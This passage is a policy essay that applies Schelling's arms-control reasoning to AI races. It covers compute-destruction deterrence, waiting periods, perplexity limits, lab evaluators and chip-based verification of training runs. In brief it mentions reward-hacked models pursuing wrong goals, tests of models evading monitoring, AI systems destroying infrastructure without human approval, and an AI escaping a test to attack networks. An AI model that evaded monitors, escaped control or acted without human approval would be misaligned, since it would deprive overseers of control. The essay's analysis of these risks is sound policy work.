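Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes mutually assured compute destruction, a mechanism that would back inspection with a threat. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular messages from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. Either country could then destroy the other's computing power if it detected a violation.

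Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, doubts that governments would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would lose its own as well and fall further behind. In the plan's projections for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. The same logic that discourages a nuclear first strike would discourage China from punishing a violation.

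Another problem with the plan is that it would speed up any later intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. It pauses progress in software but lets the stock of computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, every tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

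That would leave very little time to check an alarm. Suppose a government would lose 10 by destroying the data centres and 100 if a rival's breakout succeeded, and an alarm has a one in five chance of being true. The government can act at once and lose 10, or wait a week to check. Assume that if the alarm is true, the chance of being too late after waiting equals the share of the explosion that fits into that week.

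| Length of the explosion | Chance that a week is too long | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 2.3 | Wait |
| Two weeks | 50% | 11 | Destroy at once |
| One day | 100% | 20 | Destroy at once |

In the last two rows, a government that reasons perfectly destroys most of the world's AI infrastructure because of an alarm that is probably false. Its rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to protect its data centres or to strike first whenever it thinks an alarm is likely. Schelling feared the same crisis instability when military forces had to be used quickly.

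Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would stop governments from hesitating, but it would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm, as officers at NORAD did in 1980.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, written by one of the plan's authors, defends the plan as a significant improvement on the present situation, even if countries otherwise have to muddle through. It concedes that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The defence is strongest while an intelligence explosion would still be slow. If cheating were visible and a response could wait for evidence, neither side would gain much from a secret sprint, and both could proceed carefully. As the time available to respond shrinks, the pressure to build first gives way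 under the plan to pressure to attack first.

Forethought's alternative is to limit chips from the start and let software improve slowly. Software advances are easier to hide and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. But this approach would limit how much faster a possible intelligence explosion could get, and a government that received an alarm would have more time to check whether it was true.

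## Changing the situation instead of the people

If a danger would remain even with leaders who reasoned flawlessly, replacing the leaders will not remove it. Removing it requires changing what they stand to gain, what they can see or how long they have to decide. Schelling thought that enemies could make such changes together and remain enemies. Helping the other side can be self-interested, as when one partner buys the other a padlock for their shared vault because they can't do business until both locks are on it.

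In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first. A state could therefore gain by giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise if its rival did the same. This did not require trust. Schelling thought rivals would see their common interest more easily if they admitted their distrust, as ancient despots did when they exchanged hostages.

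In his model of the burglary, such a bargain can have a large effect. If both sides make their forces harder to surprise, so that a successful attack is worth four tenths as much as peace instead of nine tenths, they can tolerate a 60 per cent risk of an irrational attack instead of 10 per cent, even though their intentions have not changed.

Each mechanism calls for a different change:

| Source of danger | What has to change | Example |
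|---|---|---|
| Fear of being attacked first | A surprise attack gains less | Missile submarines |
| False alarms | Leaders have time to check, and a way to do it | Secure forces and a hotline |
| Promises that one side would later break | Cheating shows early or gains less | Inspection |
| Competitive arming | Each side can see and match the other's restraint | A halt to weapons tests |

The remedy also depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating also has to carry a penalty.

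### Making surprise attack useless

Cutting the number of weapons can make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose that 20 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and that each missile an attacker fires has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile on the ground.

| Missiles on each side | Victim's survivors after an all-out attack | Survivors if the attacker had hidden 60 extra missiles |
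|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 185 |
| 30 | 15 | 4 |

With 400 missiles each, neither side can disarm the other, even by cheating. With 30 each, either side can, and cheating makes it easier. But 30 missiles in submarines that the enemy cannot find would all survive. Schelling therefore thought that the number of weapons was a poor guide to whether an agreement was a good one, and he warned that arms control could cost more money than it saved. (More weapons would still make for a worse war if deterrence failed.)

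The same reasoning explains why strategists wanted to limit missile defence, even though it sounds harmless. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 150. If the state fires all of them, 850 get through. If the rival attacks first and destroys 850 on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining 150. The defence does little against a full attack but greatly helps a country that strikes first. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two superpowers limited themselves to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and they later reduced this to one site each.

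Inspection and surveillance can help a state see that no attack is coming. Schelling suggested that two rival countries could swap land so that each could build radar posts on the other's soil. But a satellite that warns of an attack can also find targets for one, and a device that looks reassuring when negotiations begin may look threatening a year later. He also saw a problem with judging each measure separately, because the more narrowly negotiators define a measure, the more likely it is to favour one side, whereas the biases in a large package may cancel out.

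A hotline helps rival governments clear up confusion. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain that its planes were going to help the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that had been attacked, and were not joining the war. The Soviet Union could compare that message with what the planes did next. A country that really was attacking would also deny it, so a hotline is most useful to a government whose forces are safe enough that it can wait and see.

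### When repeated dealings sustain restraint

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty or admitting inspectors. Schelling thought each held back partly because it expected the others to resume testing if it did. He pointed out that signed agreements also rely mainly on this expectation to deter violations.

With Skyrms's scores for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cheats gains 1 in the present round but loses 1 in every later round if the rival retaliates from then on. If the chance of another round is always *w*, the expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). The expected loss from this penalty is therefore at least as large as the gain from cheating when *w* is at least one half.

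If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat collects the gain in each of them, and the condition becomes

*w*ᵏ ≥ ½.

When there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, restraint survives a delay of six rounds but not seven. (Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how long AI developers can hide their progress rests on the same logic.)

Restraint also fails if one betrayal becomes valuable enough. With the same 90 per cent chance, the later losses add up to 9, so a player who could gain 10 by cheating once would do it. Repetition doesn't help if the victim can't retaliate afterwards, and it helps less if players often mistake restraint for cheating. It is therefore less likely to restrain rivals in a race to superintelligence, where the last round may be worth far more than all the earlier ones and the loser may be unable to retaliate.

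The test moratorium lasted almost three years. France, which had never been part of it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing in September 1961, citing the French tests among its reasons. The United States followed within two weeks. In 1963 the three countries that had joined the moratorium signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty left underground tests legal because the governments could not agree on how to inspect for them.

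### Objections to this kind of arms control

If neither side would start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small conventional one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held territory near Kargil. Leaders can never be sure a small war will stay small, which may restrain them, and India did confine its counterattack to its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. But if fear of escalation is the restraint, it weakens as the nuclear balance looks safer.

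Statistical studies disagree about how large the effect is. Robert Rauchhaus found in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) that pairs of nuclear states were much less likely to fight a war but took more risks in lesser disputes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined the question in 2015 with different methods and found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in either respect.

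A second objection concerns the other agreement of 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles has none left, while its victim still has 200. If each carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using 667 missiles, which leaves the victim with about 40 missiles and the attacker with 333. Striking first now looks much better, even though the number of launchers is the same.

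The superpowers did put more warheads on their missiles in the 1970s and make them more accurate. Defenders of arms control can reply that the agreement limited the wrong thing, and that submarines kept either side from disarming the other. That is fair, but the negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count silos and could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. Limiting what rivals can observe may push them to compete in ways that are harder to verify.

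The third objection is that mutual vulnerability protects the superpowers better than their allies. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities whatever the United States did, Europeans had reason to doubt that an American president would risk those cities for them. President Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear force. Schelling answered that American troops in Europe would be among the first to die in an invasion. Their deaths would make it hard for the United States to stay out, so the invader would face some risk of nuclear war. This answer may well be right, but it relies on keeping some of the danger that arms control is supposed to reduce.

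### Pacing and waiting periods in AI

AI developers' proposals from autumn 2026 also try to change the situation. Martin points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that investors make it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to slow down alone, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and AI stocks fell after their leaders called for restraint.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the proposal into an outline for American legislation. Its most concrete remedy is a waiting period before a developer can use a powerful new model to help build the next one. According to The Straits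 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period limits how often new generations of models can be developed. If each generation must wait 90 days before working on its successor, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so it gives people more chances to intervene but does not ensure that they will have enough time.

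To check compliance, someone needs to know when a model finished training and when its developer began using it for research on its successor. The developer's records would show this, but its rivals can't see them. A developer could also evade the rule by calling a new model an update to an old one, or by using it for safety research that happens to improve capabilities. A pause can have unclear boundaries even when the developer acts in good faith. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during its delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

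Amodei thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Unlike a voluntary promise, a law with penalties would change what American developers gain by cheating. Some critics want the law to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer could also set itself a speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would put the developer behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes going first less risky, as it was under the test moratorium, which let each country resume testing if the others did. But a developer that considers itself the most careful, as several do, will find the exception easy to invoke.

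Amodei also hopes to change incentives without an agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He reports that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that the method makes developers race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current standards are far too low.

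### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether the developer could reliably monitor its models' behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in training as a reason for common standards. If every leading developer had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind by being cautious.

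This requires a measure that all of them accept. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Perplexity is usually reported as its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last of these models. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

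Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and arguing that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and misses what it gains later from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for completing tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the comparison for OpenAI's models, using an Anthropic version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

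| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Like the 1972 limit on launchers, it would also encourage competition in whatever it left out. Kaplan warned that developers might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

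Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies that use different data. The second problem matters more for cheating, because a developer that chooses its own test text can pick one that makes its model look weaker. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from private code.

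Even so, the measure has some use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought the measure much better than counting computing power alone, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Publishing the measure also lets rivals see progress they would otherwise have to guess at.

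Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give negotiators more to argue about, and the details may be out of date by the time everyone agrees, as Schelling found with weapons.

A developer that stays outside the agreement gains whenever the others stop at a limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to accept the same measurements. Pachocki's essay gave one example of a safety milestone, a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but did not specify how to measure success or who would check it.

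### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators who work inside a developer could observe much of what these limits depend on. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The evaluators could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting them to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to. METR, which began assessing Anthropic under an agreement made in October, has since reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which rivals could not have learned from the models on sale.

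A company could still defect by hiding a project from the evaluators, or by ending their access just before a decisive step. Ending their access would at least be a public warning, like a government expelling weapons inspectors. Because the evaluators cannot punish anyone, they are better at reassuring companies that fear their rivals will defect than at deterring a company that expects to gain by defecting.

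The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also includes outside evaluation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, so a pass could mean different things at different companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

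### Verifying limits on training across borders

Governments are unlikely to give foreign evaluators free access to their most important AI companies. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international agency with inspection powers and suggested a cap on how much AI could improve each year. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable.

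Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, worked out how such tracking might catch a forbidden training run in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match the fingerprints to the records. They would then repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine. The inspectors would not need to take away a copy of the model.

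Sampling makes this less work. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run. If every chip keeps its fingerprints, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

The method depends on knowing where the chips are, because a sample can't include chips that a government has hidden. Someone also has to design hardware that its owner can't tamper with. And the limit has to be low enough to matter. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that applied only above that level would have missed them. A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous systems but would require inspectors to look for much smaller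 runs.

Without such inspections, Amodei thinks American developers can slow down safely only while they stay ahead of China. If they moved at half speed and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would last a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is too pessimistic. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from, so limits on American developers would probably use up only part of the lead. This supports the view in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic rules may be good.

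A larger lead may not make the United States more willing to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer. If the fear of losing doesn't depend on the size of the lead, more export controls will not lead to more restraint, and they will give China another reason to race.

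Neither government has accepted a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. But later in September the two presidents agreed to hold regular talks on the risks of AI. They also agreed to set up a direct communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If an AI system escaped from one country's test and attacked the other's networks, the channel could let the first government explain what had happened. As with the hotline, the other government would need the time and the means to check that explanation.
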